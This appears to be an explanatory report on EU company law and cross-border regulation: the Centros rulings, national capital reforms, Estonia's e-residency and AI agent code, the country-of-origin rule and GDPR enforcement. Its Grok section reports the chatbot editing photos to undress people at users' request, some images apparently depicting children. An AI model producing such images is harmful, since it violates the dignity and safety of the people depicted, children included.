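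One of these companies was Munich Stylist Limited, a hairdresser's in Munich that its founder registered in Britain in December 2003. Its only director lived in Bavaria, and its office was a Huddersfield address that German registration agents used. It should also have registered in Bavaria as a branch of a foreign company, but it had not done so by January 2005. Many founders seem to have ignored this duty, so British records give a fuller count of these companies than the registers in the founders' own countries.

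From 1997 to 1999, an average of 146 such companies a year came from each of the other countries now covered by the rulings. From 2003 to 2006 the average was 671, for a total of more than 67,000 companies, over 41,000 of them from Germany. Without Germany the later average would be about 270, so the rise in a typical country was much smaller. The study's main results still hold when Germany is left out.

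Most of the growth came several years after Centros. Germany at first ignored the ruling, and founders could not be sure that a German court would accept a British company until the Court of Justice decided Überseering in November 2002. Founders in Germany registered 1,164 companies in Britain in 2002 and 16,438 in 2006.

To test whether Britain had become more attractive to all founders regardless of the rulings, Becht and colleagues looked at founders from outside the EU, whose home countries had no duty to accept a British company. Registrations from those countries rose too, but without the sharp increase that began in the EU in 2002. The share of the German companies with an address used by at least 100 firms also rose, from about 16% before Centros to about 92% after Überseering. Both results suggest that the rulings caused most of the growth.

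### Why founders chose Britain

Founders registered companies in Britain much more often when forming one at home was expensive. Becht and colleagues estimated that the annual number of British registrations rose by about 125 more in countries with high minimum capital requirements than in those with low ones. High set-up fees had a similar effect. The number of official procedures and the time they took made no measurable difference. Outside the EU, high capital requirements did not lead more founders to register in Britain, as one would expect if only the rulings made a British company usable at home.

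Language and unfamiliar law were weak barriers, partly because founders could use registration agents. These firms file the papers in Britain, provide a postal address and often supply a company secretary, so the founder hardly has to deal with the British authorities. The largest German agent, Go Ahead, registered 36 companies in 1997 and 10,844 in 2006, using addresses in Birmingham. German agents together registered 16,748 companies in 2006, very close to the number Becht and colleagues found from directors' home addresses.

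Almost all the founders were starting small businesses. The average company had two directors and an expected life of less than three years. Hardly any founders used the public limited company, Britain's form for large firms. Britain's minimum capital for that form was among the highest in the EU.

### One founder's sums

Suppose a hairdresser in Munich in 2005 needs €5,000 for chairs and dryers. According to Becht and colleagues, a German private company, or GmbH, requires €25,000 in capital and costs about €1,000 to set up, while a British company requires €2 and costs €425. The GmbH can spend its capital on equipment or rent, but the hairdresser has to find the €25,000 first, and her business needs only a fifth of it.

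The British company costs more to run because it must file annual accounts in Britain and the founder has to pay an agent to provide its address and secretary. She owes German tax either way. Suppose the extra costs come to €800 a year and she can borrow at 8%.

| Her position | Cost of the German company over three years | Cost of the British company over three years |
|---|---|---|
| She has €25,000 in idle savings | €1,000 | €2,825 |
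| She has €5,000 and borrows €20,000 to meet the German minimum | €5,800 | €2,825 |

The founder should choose the German company if she has savings. If she has to borrow, interest of €1,600 a year makes the British company almost €3,000 cheaper. If no bank will lend to her, she can form only the British company.

According to Gelter, German founders probably underestimated the ongoing accounting duties of a British company and how strictly the authorities enforced them. The register struck off companies that repeatedly failed to file. He considers this a likely reason why the British company form began to lose popularity in Germany around 2006, two years before Germany changed its own law.

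### How other governments changed their law

Gelter calls it defensive regulatory competition when a state tries to stop its own founders from registering abroad by removing what they dislike in its company law. The state may do this to keep control over the law that governs businesses on its territory. Gelter suspects that lawyers and notaries also influenced these changes, since they lose fees when founders register elsewhere.

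Four reforms show the different forms this took:

| State | Year | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2003 | Ordinary formation procedure | A new type of company that founders could form within 24 hours |
| France | 2003 | Minimum capital of €7,500 | Founders choose the amount, from €1 |
| Germany | 2008 | Minimum capital of €25,000 | A variant of the GmbH with no minimum, which must retain profits until it reaches the ordinary amount |
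| Netherlands | 2012 | Minimum capital of €18,000 | One cent |

Belgium created a "starter" company in 2010 and abolished the minimum capital requirement for private companies in 2019. The Czech Republic reduced its minimum capital to one koruna.

The Dutch reform is the clearest case of a defensive motive. In consultation documents quoted by Becht and colleagues, the government wrote that the Dutch private company "must take on the competition with foreign legal forms". The German documents also gave competition from British law as a reason for reform.

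The French reform is harder to explain this way. France passed it in August 2003, before the sharp rise in British registrations, and French founders had been forming a roughly steady 1,100 to 1,500 companies a year in Britain since 1997. The government may mainly have wanted more small businesses. Gelter also allows for such motives, including a wish to do better in *Doing Business*, the World Bank's ranking of countries by ease of running a company.

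French founders used their new freedom to start companies with less capital. In the Paris area, the share of new private companies with less than €7,500 in capital rose from 1.7% in August 2003 to 36.6% in 2005. Only about one in twenty chose the symbolic €1, and most put in between €500 and €7,500.

Becht and colleagues conclude that the French and Spanish reforms stopped the rapid growth in registrations abroad. Their figures support this better for France than for Spain, where the number of founders going to Britain doubled from 279 in 2003 to 564 in 2006. The Spanish reform made it faster to form a company, but speed had made no difference to founders' choices.

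### Did the German reform keep founders at home?

Registrations in Britain by German founders fell after the 2008 reform, but they had already been falling. To separate the reform's effect from the earlier decline, Gelter compared Germany with Austria. The two countries share a language and have similar company law, and their founders had started registering companies in Britain at about the same time. Austria kept its €35,000 capital requirement for several years after the German reform.

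Gelter counted British companies for each month from 2000 to 2016. He relied on directors' citizenship because by then they no longer had to publish their home addresses. His preferred count included only companies that shared an office address with 100 others, to leave out Germans and Austrians who lived and worked in Britain.

In 2006, founders from Germany formed about 21 times as many British companies as founders from Austria did. By 2010 the ratio had fallen to slightly less than nine, although Germany has ten times Austria's population. After allowing for the state of industry in each country, Gelter estimated that the reform cut German registrations by 59% to 65% relative to Austrian ones.

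He nevertheless calls the effect minor, because most of the decline had come earlier. If registrations had already dropped from 1,000 a month to 300, for example, a further cut of 60% would remove only 180. The Austrian numbers also fell after 2006, although Austria had no such reform, which supports the explanation that founders in both countries had learned what a British company cost to run. The ratio between the two countries had also started to shrink before November 2008, so the comparison may overstate the reform's effect.

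A second comparison, between Belgium and the Netherlands, gave a less reliable result. The Belgian starter company seems to have reduced Belgian registrations in Britain only if one assumes that they would otherwise have kept growing faster than Dutch ones.

Gelter also doubts that the reforms were necessary. British companies made up almost 15% of all new companies in Germany in two years, but they did not exceed 5% for more than one year in any other country he examined. Most of those in Germany were inactive by 2017. He thinks the foreign companies never permanently undermined any state's authority over company law.

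### Moving creditor protection into insolvency law

A government could also keep its protection for creditors by relabelling company law as insolvency law. Under the EU's Insolvency Regulation, a German rule that counts as insolvency law applies even to a British company if its centre of main interests is in Munich. Gelter calls this relabelling "insolvencification".

Germany used both methods in a single 2008 law. The law created a type of company with no minimum capital. It also moved two rules into the insolvency statute: directors are liable if they fail to file for insolvency in time, and owners who have lent money to their company are repaid after other creditors.

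The Court of Justice went further in the Kornhaas case. Simona Kornhaas was the director of a company registered in Britain that became insolvent in Germany. German law made directors repay money they had paid out after their company became insolvent, and the liquidator demanded repayment from her. The rule was then in the German statute on private companies, which suggested that it was company law and could not apply to a British company.

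In December 2015 the Court held that the rule belonged to insolvency law because of what it did, regardless of which statute contained it. It added that the rule did not restrict freedom of establishment, since it applied only after the company had been formed and had become insolvent. Germany therefore did not have to justify the rule under the Gebhard test. The Dutch rules in Inspire Art, by contrast, made directors liable from the start for not meeting the local capital requirement.

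Wolf-Georg Ringe, a legal scholar whom Gelter cites, found the Court's reasoning unpersuasive. Other scholars disagree about how far it extends. It might cover only measures that count as insolvency law under the EU regulation, or it might let host states impose many rules for creditors without justifying them, as long as the rules do not concern how a company is formed.

If a program that owns nothing runs the company, a host state would have to extend this liability to whoever controls the program. The Kornhaas ruling allows this to some extent, if the liability arises from the insolvency.

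### Why no European Delaware emerged

Gerner-Beuerle, Mucciarelli and colleagues concluded in *The Illusion of Motion* (2019) that Europe's corporate landscape had changed little in the twenty years since Centros. Very few large companies had adopted the company law of a state where they were not headquartered. Governments had competed mainly by lowering minimum capital requirements and making companies easier to form, changes that matter most to very small firms.

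They attribute this partly to weak financial incentives for states and partly to how little founders gain from choosing a company law. A firm that registers abroad changes only some of its legal obligations. It keeps others, such as those under insolvency law, and takes on a more complicated structure. For most companies, the benefit is too small to justify the added complexity. Minimum capital requirements were an exception because they were a large and certain burden that a founder could avoid from the first day.

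An earlier study by the same team, *Why Do Businesses Incorporate in other EU Member States?* (Gerner-Beuerle, Mucciarelli and colleagues, 2018), shows more movement among small companies. The team searched a database of 14.7 million private companies in all 28 states then in the EU. They estimated that about 420,000 had founders from another member state who did not live in the state of registration. Britain had 227,000 of these, more than half. Estonia came second with about 33,500, a rough extrapolation from incomplete records.

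They also found that states with a clear incorporation rule attracted more foreign founders than states that kept elements of the real seat rule, and that the rule mattered more than the cost of formation. Founders also preferred nearby countries and those with the same official language. However, the data cover a single point in time, and states with a clear incorporation rule also tend to have other features that founders may like, such as freedom to arrange a company's internal affairs.

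Gelter calls foreign founders' use of British companies fleeting, while the 2018 study by Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues reports that registrations in Britain kept rising until 2015 and spread to founders from every member state. They disagree because they treat migrants differently. A Polish builder who lives in London and registers a company there has not avoided Polish law, but he appears in the data as a Polish founder. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues subtract such people by assuming that migrants form companies as often as everyone else. They accept that migrants may do so more often, for instance because they find it harder to get other jobs, in which case too many companies remain in the count. Gelter avoids this problem by counting only companies registered at shared addresses, and on his measure the strong growth after 2009 disappears.

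### What Brexit changed

British companies lost their freedom of establishment when EU law stopped applying to Britain at the end of 2020, and their position has since depended on the law of each host state. A state with an incorporation rule, such as the Netherlands, can still recognise them, but EU law no longer stops it from imposing conditions like those in Inspire Art. Germany still applies the real seat rule to companies from outside the European Economic Area, so a hairdresser in Munich who kept her British company risked becoming personally liable for its debts.

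Soon after the 2016 Brexit referendum, some agents began offering to set up companies in Ireland instead of Britain. According to Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues, Go Ahead was one of these agents. The researchers thought that Ireland or Cyprus might have taken Britain's place if Britain had never been in the EU.

It is hard to tell whether founders followed the agents' advice, because these counts of new registrations end in 2015 and 2016. More recent research has concentrated on other kinds of movement. *Cross-border corporate mobility in the European Union* (Biermeyer and Meyer, 2025) tracks cross-border mergers, conversions and divisions, as well as European Companies that are newly formed or move their seat. It does not count founders who register a new company abroad from the start, as nearly all those who went to Britain did.

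The national reforms stayed in force after Brexit, although the recognition of British companies had depended on Britain's EU membership. A founder in Munich can still form a German company without €25,000 in capital, and one in Amsterdam needs only a cent. Recognition mattered because it showed governments that their founders could form companies abroad, but the British approach to capital spread mainly because other states changed their own law. Even at the peak, fewer than one in six new businesses in Germany chose the British company form, whereas the reforms were open to every founder in the country.

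A law that allowed software to run a company might put less pressure on other governments than a law without a minimum capital requirement did. Minimum capital requirements kept out founders who had no savings, but most founders can satisfy a human-director rule by taking the post themselves. Even a founder who lets a program make every decision can do this, so she gains from registering abroad mainly if she wants to avoid a director's duties and liability. Unless many founders want that, few will leave a country that keeps its human-director rule.

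## Estonia's e-residency and its plan to register AI agents

After Centros, many founders who registered companies in Britain paid an agent to file the papers. Estonia, a Baltic state with about 1.4 million residents, lets people abroad do most of this themselves. Since December 2014 it has offered e-residency, a state-issued digital identity that people who have never lived in Estonia can use to found and run a company there. In June 2026 its government announced a second scheme, an identifier for AI software that acts on a person's behalf.

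### From application to company

Suppose a translator in Lyon wants an Estonian company. She goes through five steps:

1. She applies online with a copy of her passport, a photograph and an explanation of why she wants e-residency, and pays a fee.
2. The Estonian Police and Border Guard Board checks her background and may refuse her.
3. She collects a digital identity card in person at an Estonian embassy or another pick-up point, where staff check who she is and take her fingerprints.
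4. She logs in to the Estonian company register with the card and a PIN, enters the details of her company, and signs the application with a second PIN.
5. From then on she uses the card to sign contracts, file annual reports and declare the company's taxes.

She still needs an address in Estonia and, if she manages the company from Lyon, a local contact person to receive official documents. Specialist firms sell both services, so intermediaries have kept part of their business. She needs almost no capital, because Estonia abolished its €2,500 minimum for private companies in 2023. But the company must have a management board, and Estonian law allows only humans to sit on it.

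E-residency does not make the translator an Estonian citizen, give her the right to live in Estonia, or change where she pays tax. Her company is taxable in Estonia because she registered it there, but if she does all its work in Lyon, France may tax its profits too. The card does not entitle her to a bank account, and a bank may turn her away if she has no other connection with the country.

By early 2025 more than 120,000 people had become e-residents and founded more than 30,000 companies. Estonia earns tens of millions of euros a year from these companies, mainly through ordinary taxes on wages and distributed profits. This income is useful, but even a small state like Estonia has not so far depended on it. It makes up less than 1% of the budget, a far smaller share than Delaware earns from registrations.

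### What e-residency exports

E-residency makes Estonian company law easier to use from abroad but does not change the law of other states. The translator's company would have the same right to do business in France if she had travelled to Tallinn and signed the papers before a notary.

The programme could still increase the effect of a future change in Estonian company law. If Estonia let software sit on a management board, tens of thousands of people abroad would already hold the card they needed to found such a company. In a member state without a similar programme, mostly founders who lived there or hired a local lawyer would use the same change.

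Other governments have copied Estonia's e-residency. Lithuania introduced its own version in 2021, and Azerbaijan and Ukraine have set up similar schemes outside the EU. EU Directive 2019/1151 also requires every member state to let founders form at least some types of limited company entirely online. Estonia's example may have encouraged the directive, but many governments already wanted cheaper company formation for their own citizens.

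### Fraud and money laundering

The police check an applicant's background before the applicant has a company. They can look for a criminal record or a false passport, but they can't know what the company will do two years later in a country where they have no powers. Estonia can withdraw e-residency after an abuse is discovered, but the company's customers may already have lost their money.

Two scandals made Estonian banks and authorities more careful. Between 2007 and 2015, customers living abroad moved about €200 billion through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank, and much of it was suspicious. Most of this happened before e-residency existed, so the programme did not cause it, but banks afterwards became reluctant to accept customers without local ties. From 2017, Estonia also licensed more than a thousand cryptocurrency businesses under light rules. Many had no real activity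 in the country, and from 2020 the authorities revoked most of the licences. Owners abroad could set up such a company through e-residency or through a lawyer with a power of attorney.

In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chip in Estonia's ID cards that could have let an attacker work out a card's secret key. That November the government suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards, including those of e-residents, until their holders updated them. Such a flaw also matters to other member states, because EU law requires them to trust Estonian cards.

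### What EU identity law makes other states accept

That obligation comes from Regulation 910/2014, known as eIDAS, and from its 2024 revision, Regulation 2024/1183. The original regulation covers electronic signatures and seals, which show who signed or issued a document, and electronic identification, which shows who is logging in. The revision adds a digital identity wallet, an app in which people keep official documents such as an identity card or a diploma. Every member state must offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026.

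| Instrument | Who can hold it | What other member states must do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified electronic signature | A human being | Treat it as equal to a handwritten signature |
| Qualified electronic seal | A company or other legal person | Presume that the document comes from that company and that nobody has altered it |
| Notified means of identification | A human being or a legal person | Accept it for logging in to public services that require no higher level of security |
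| Identity wallet | A human being or a legal person | Accept it in public services that require electronic identification |

A "qualified" signature or seal meets the regulation's strictest requirements and relies on a certificate from a supervised provider. A member state "notifies" a means of identification by submitting it to the Commission, after the other states have had a chance to examine its security. From about the end of 2027, banks and some other private businesses must also accept wallets if their customers want to use them.

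Estonia notified its cards in 2018, including the one it gives to e-residents. When the Estonian police approve an applicant from India, public services in the other member states must therefore accept her electronic identity as proof of who she is, although none of them examined her application. The card does not entitle her to anything further. A French tax office must let her identify herself with it, but French law still determines what she owes and which forms she may file.

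The rules on signatures are similarly limited, because eIDAS leaves national rules on the form and validity of contracts in place. If French law requires a notary for the sale of a house, the translator's Estonian signature does not replace the notary.

### The agent code, from June to November 2026

Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced the second scheme after a meeting of Eesti.ai, an AI advisory board he had set up. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the aim was to let AI act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could check. At present, someone who wants an AI agent to prepare a tax return may have to let it do everything they can do online. Under the scheme, they could limit it to viewing data, for instance, or to preparing payments up to a certain sum.

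The September version of the plan had more detail. Tähismaa (2026), in *Ministeerium*, reports that Estonian citizens, people with a right to live in Estonia and e-residents could all register an agent, and that one person could have several for different purposes. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, gave the example of an agent that may pay bills of up to €100 but needs its owner's approval for larger ones. The government was preparing three trials:

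- summarising ten years of a person's blood tests from the health insurance fund's data;
- filing value added tax and payroll tax returns;
- paying bills through a bank, with limited rights.

Vahtras ran the e-residency programme before she became minister, and she presented the code as part of making Estonia the best place to found and run companies in the age of AI. Small companies regularly have to file tax returns, so the second trial could be useful to e-residents. The translator in Lyon could remain her company's director and leave its returns to an agent. Legally, the agent would be software used by a human director, so company law would not need to change.

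Government bodies and private experts had 12 days to comment on the draft law. By 19 October, practitioners, public authorities and lawyers had criticised it, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia. The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the company sent 11 pages of comments, called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and advised ministries to reject it as written. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline, and no ministry did.

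Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, objected that registering an agent does not make it secure. He said the agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person can with an Estonian identity card. Otherwise, people who gave broad powers to a weakly protected agent would lower the security of the whole system. Cybernetica develops authentication technology, so it may gain from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. Vahtras's €100 limit protects the owner only if the bank can tell her agent from a thief's program that presents the same code.

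The June announcement had included companies, but the government then narrowed the plan. At first, only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, and the government will assess how this works before going further. An AI-run company therefore could not obtain a code in its own name, and any agent it used would have to act under a human's code.

*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 12 November the cabinet approved a bill to amend the Public Information Act and let people register an agent code. The amendment concerns public data and registers, not company law. Its stated purpose is to make clear whether a person or that person's agent is acting, and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and tied to a particular human, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). Supporters called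 the plan bold, while critics called it a publicity stunt.

Cabinet approval does not make the bill law. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must still pass it, and an election is due in March 2027.

### Why the code gives AI no legal rights

Estonia's plan to register AI agents would extend to software a system of delegation that Estonians already use for each other, according to Luukas Ilves, the government's former chief information officer, in *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026). Giving his personal view, he writes that the plan does not aim to give agents new rights or legal personhood. He rejects Bloomberg's June headline, "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", and a former Estonian minister's claim that the country was preparing to create the first official non-human member of society.

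Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, which public registers, banks and pharmacies all use to identify them. The code is not secret and gives no access by itself. An accountant who files a client's tax return logs in under her own code, and the tax authority's system shows what the client has allowed her to do. Each permission links two codes and records what it covers and when it ends.

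This system has no separate identity for software. When an agent logs in with its owner's card and PIN, the tax authority sees only the owner. In the design Ilves describes, the owner would get a second code in the same format, probably beginning with 9, and permissions could be granted to that code. The code would belong to the owner and would not identify a particular program. Taavi Kotka, whom Ilves cites, argues that someone may run dozens of agents in a day and needs one separate identity for all of them.

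Kotka's version would be simpler for the owner but would give outsiders less information. A bank would know that one of the owner's agents had made a payment, but not which one. If that agent went wrong and the owner blocked the code, all their other agents might stop working too. The October plan avoids this problem for now by covering only one agent per person, which makes it less useful to people who run several.

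Vahtras agrees with Ilves on the legal point. In September the ministry said that an agent would not be a separate person or have rights of its own, and that everything it did would be linked to the human who put it to use. In October she added that the codes would not give agents an identity of their own. But the government had encouraged the misunderstanding. Its June announcement referred to digital identities for AI agents, and Michal called the plan an "AI personal identification code" in a post quoted in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026).

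A registered agent could not own property or owe money. If it paid the wrong bill, its owner, the bank and perhaps the software's maker would have to resolve the mistake, much as they would if the agent were unregistered. The register would mainly make it easier to prove that software had acted and for whom.

### Would another member state have to honour an agent code?

The translator might register an agent in Estonia and send it to file a form with the French tax authority. Under the September plan, service providers in Estonia may decide whether to admit agents and on what conditions, so an Estonian bank could refuse the agent's code. It would be odd if the French authority had to accept the same code.

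Freedom of establishment does not help her, because the agent is not a company. Her best argument would be that member states have a duty to accept notified means of identification. But eIDAS defines identification as establishing who a natural or legal person is, including a natural person who represents someone else. Software is neither kind of person, so Estonia could not notify a scheme that identified the agents themselves.

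Estonia might argue that the code identifies the owner, since it is her second code. But a means of identification with the required level of security must be designed so that one can assume only its owner controls it. An agent that works overnight without supervision does not fit this requirement well, and the other member states would examine this before Estonia could notify the scheme. The code is also only a number in a register, so it would need the kind of strong authentication that Ansper found missing before it could count as a means of identification.

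An agent also could not sign in its own name, because under eIDAS only a natural person can create an electronic signature, and she must be able to keep the means of signing under her sole control. A company can use an electronic seal, which software can apply automatically to thousands of invoices, and other states must accept a qualified seal as evidence of where a document came from. But the seal belongs to the company and does not show the recipient whether a person or a program applied it.

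If the translator uses the agent code and openly declares that software is acting, the French authority may refuse. If she instead gives the agent her card and PINs, which the code is meant to make unnecessary, the authority receives what looks like her ordinary signature and will normally accept it. A court might hold that she lost sole control of her signature by doing so, but someone would have to discover what had happened. Unless other states also agree to admit agents, people who deal with authorities abroad will have a reason to hide their agents.

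Unlike a login, a contract does not require France to recognise the agent code. If the agent orders paper from a shop in Lyon, the shop can hold the translator to the order under ordinary contract law, provided that the law treats the agent's message as hers. The code might help the shop prove this, because a French court could read it as evidence, just as it can read a foreign company's internal records.

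If France set up its own register, it might have to treat agents registered in Estonia and France equally. If it admitted agents registered in France and rejected equally secure Estonian ones, an Estonian business could complain that this hindered its freedom to provide services. France could still insist on its own security requirements if it applied them to everyone and could justify them.

According to Tähismaa's report, the Estonian government wants to raise the recognition of agents' digital identity at EU level after the trials, so it does not seem to expect automatic recognition. Recognition at EU level would require other governments to agree, whereas Denmark had to accept Centros regardless.

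### Could the code spread as a technical standard?

Michal said in June that Estonia could shape one of the standards of the next digital age, and Vahtras hopes that the code will become a model for Europe. Estonia has exported government technology before. Finland and later Iceland adopted X-Road, the Estonian system through which public registers exchange data. No treaty required them to, but adopting it let them use software that already worked. Finland and Estonia set up a joint institute in 2017 to develop X-Road.

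The agent code would be harder to copy, because it depends on a personal number that nearly every Estonian institution uses. Portugal's constitution prohibits a single national number for citizens, and Germany long avoided one out of concern for privacy. The EU's wallet also follows a different model from Estonia's. Ilves explains that the Estonian number is an address under which many institutions store their records, whereas most digital identity systems abroad issue credentials, which let people prove a fact about themselves while revealing as little else as possible.

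An agent's permissions would be easier to use in other member states than its identification number. A credential in a digital identity wallet could record who has authorised the agent, for which tasks and until when. The 2024 revision of eIDAS already lists powers to represent natural or legal persons among the facts that wallet users should be able to prove from official registers. Those powers normally belong to a human or a company, so a common format for software would need additional rules. Even then, a French authority could accept the credential as genuine but decline to deal with the agent.

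Private businesses could adopt the Estonian format before other governments do. A bank that operates in several member states might find it useful for limiting payments by agents and decide to use it in all of them. Its customers in France would then be using a rule first tried in Estonia, although neither France nor the EU had legislated. This is only a possibility for now, since Estonia has not yet registered an agent and banks have their own ways to limit what a program may spend.

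## Licences and supervision by one state that hold for the whole EU

EU law already obliges every member state to accept many goods, online services and financial licences that another member state has allowed, although Estonia can't make other states accept its agent codes. This mutual recognition determines what a company may sell abroad and which authority supervises it. Whether the company legally exists there is a separate question, covered by the Centros line of rulings. Certificates for AI systems under the AI Act also depend on mutual recognition.

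### Cassis de Dijon: a French liqueur in German shops

In 1976 Rewe, a German retail group, wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur containing 15% to 20% alcohol. The authority that ran the German spirits monopoly told Rewe that it needed no import licence but could not sell the liqueur, because German law required drinks of this kind to contain at least 25% alcohol. Rewe sued, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether this requirement was compatible with the free movement of goods.

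Germany defended the minimum alcohol content on grounds of health and fair trade. It argued that weak drinks accustom people to alcohol more easily than strong ones. It also argued that makers of weaker liqueurs could undercut their competitors, because high tax made alcohol the most expensive ingredient. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the European Court of Justice replied that German shops already sold many weak drinks and that people often dilute strong ones. It added that a label showing the origin and alcohol content would be enough to inform buyers.

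Under the rule the case established, a product lawfully on the market in one member state may in principle enter the market in all the others. A state can still exclude the product if this is necessary for an important aim, such as protecting public health or consumers, keeping trade fair or collecting tax. Since 2020, an EU regulation has also required an authority that excludes such a product to give the seller its reasons.

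Germany had warned that free circulation would impose on everyone "the lowest alcohol content permitted in any of the Member States". The Court did not dispute that prediction, but thought a label would protect buyers well enough.

Labels work for liqueur because anyone can read them, but they help much less with a crypto exchange, because customers cannot check how it guards their assets. For services like these, the EU often writes common rules, and a single member state's authority applies them to each company. The other states then have to trust that authority as well as the rules.

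### Online services and the country-of-origin rule

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 covers most websites and apps. The state where a provider is established supervises it, and other states may not restrict its service for reasons within the "coordinated field", which includes most legal requirements for starting and running an online business. The exceptions include tax, copyright and the obligations in consumer contracts.

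A host state can still act against a particular service that threatens public policy, public health, public security or consumers. It must first ask the home state to deal with the problem. If the home state doesn't do enough, the host state must notify it and the Commission before acting. In an emergency, the host state may act at once and explain afterwards.

France lost the Airbnb case because it had skipped these steps. A French association of accommodation businesses complained that Airbnb was working as an estate agent without the licence that the Hoguet Law of 1970 required. Paris prosecutors brought charges, and the investigating judge asked the Court of Justice whether the directive protected the company, according to European Law Blog's *A regulatory conundrum in the platform economy, case C-390/18 Airbnb Ireland* (2020).

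In December 2019 the Court held that the EU's E-Commerce Directive covered Airbnb, because matching hosts with guests was a separate service from the accommodation. Elvinger Hoss' *E-Commerce Directive* explains that France could not enforce the Hoguet Law against Airbnb because it had told neither Ireland nor the Commission about the law. France had to notify them even though the law was thirty years older than the directive, according to the Court's press release. The judges did not decide whether France could have required the licence if it had followed the procedure.

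Four years later the Court reached a broader conclusion. In 2021 Austria had passed a law requiring communication platforms, including foreign ones, to set up systems for reporting and checking possibly illegal content. Google, Meta and TikTok, which serve the EU through Irish companies, asked the Austrian regulator to confirm that the law did not apply to them. The regulator refused, and they went to court, arguing that only Ireland could impose such duties on them. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2023) advised the judges to rule in the companies' favour.

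The Court of Justice of the EU agreed in November 2023 that a host state may take measures against an individual service but may not subject providers from other member states to "general and abstract obligations" (*Combating illegal content on the Internet*, 2023). Baker McKenzie's *CJEU curtails EU Member States' regulatory powers over online services* summarises the Court's reasoning that Austria would otherwise encroach on Ireland's powers and providers would have to obey both countries' laws.

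Austria can therefore ask Ireland to act against individual platforms, but Austria's parliament cannot pass a general rule covering all of them. In May 2024 the Court applied the same reasoning to Italy, which had required booking and shopping sites from other member states to join an Italian register and report on their finances. According to *CJEU stands by country-of-origin principle for online service providers*, only the home state regulates such services, and it is responsible for protecting the public interests listed in the directive.

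By then the EU had passed common rules on the same subject as the Austrian law. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms everywhere in the EU to let users report illegal content, and Austria repealed its own law. The act kept the country-of-origin rule, but the Commission now supervises the heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Ireland thus lost some control over the largest platforms, while home states still supervise the smaller ones.

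The country-of-origin rule would also help a company run by software. Suppose the company from state A that sells AI repair advice to householders closes its branch in state B and sells there only online. If B then requires a human to check the answers of every online advice service, B generally cannot apply that law to this company. To do so, B would have to show that this particular service was dangerous and give A the chance to act first.

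But the company would need more than a registered office in A to qualify for the country-of-origin rule. Under the directive, a provider is established where it actually does business from a fixed base for an indefinite period, and servers alone do not count as a base. If the company had no staff or premises in A, B might have to recognise it as a legal person, but it might still not qualify for the rule.

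### Data protection and Ireland

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives each company that operates across the EU a lead authority. This is the data protection authority of the state where the company has its main establishment, normally the place where it decides how to use personal data. A case then goes through four stages:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
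2. Those authorities have four weeks to object, with reasons.
3. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit.
4. The Board decides, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

Ireland leads many of the most important cases because Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X run their European business from Dublin. A company can change its lead authority by changing its structure. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. The authority could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. In February 2024, OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, and Ireland became the lead authority.

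The Board has overruled Ireland in several large cases. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for not telling users enough about how it used their data. After other authorities objected, the fine rose to €225 million in 2021. Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States, but the Board required one, and in 2023 Meta had to pay €1.2 billion.

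These powers are much weaker before the lead authority has written a draft, because the other authorities have nothing to object to. In urgent cases, another authority can impose its own measure for up to three months and ask the Board to make it apply everywhere. In July 2023 Norway, which also applies the GDPR, used this power to prohibit Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising. That October the Board told Ireland to extend the prohibition to the whole European Economic Area.

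### The Grok case

In May 2024 X began using public posts by European users to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many users learned of this only in July. In August the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the training, the first time it had used that power. The regulator moved fast because it had "significant concerns", according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. X agreed almost at once to suspend the training.

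Within days noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints in nine countries. It argued that Ireland was negotiating safeguards without asking whether X needed consent to use the posts. In September X promised the court that it would permanently stop using the data, and the Commission ended the case.

Proceedings in one Irish court protected users throughout the EU within about a month. However, X paid no fine, and no authority ruled on whether the training had been lawful. Because the case ended with a promise to the court, there was also no draft decision to which the other authorities could object. Ireland asked the Board for a general opinion on AI models, which it issued that December, but authorities still had to judge each model individually.

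In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission returned to the question, opening an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* suggests that xAI's purchase of X may have prompted the inquiry. The regulator opened another in February 2026, after Grok had edited photographs to undress people at users' request. PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* reports that researchers said some of the images appeared to show children. This second inquiry is examining whether X complied with its duties under the GDPR (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The regulator does not appear to have decided either inquiry yet.

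### Crypto licences and Malta

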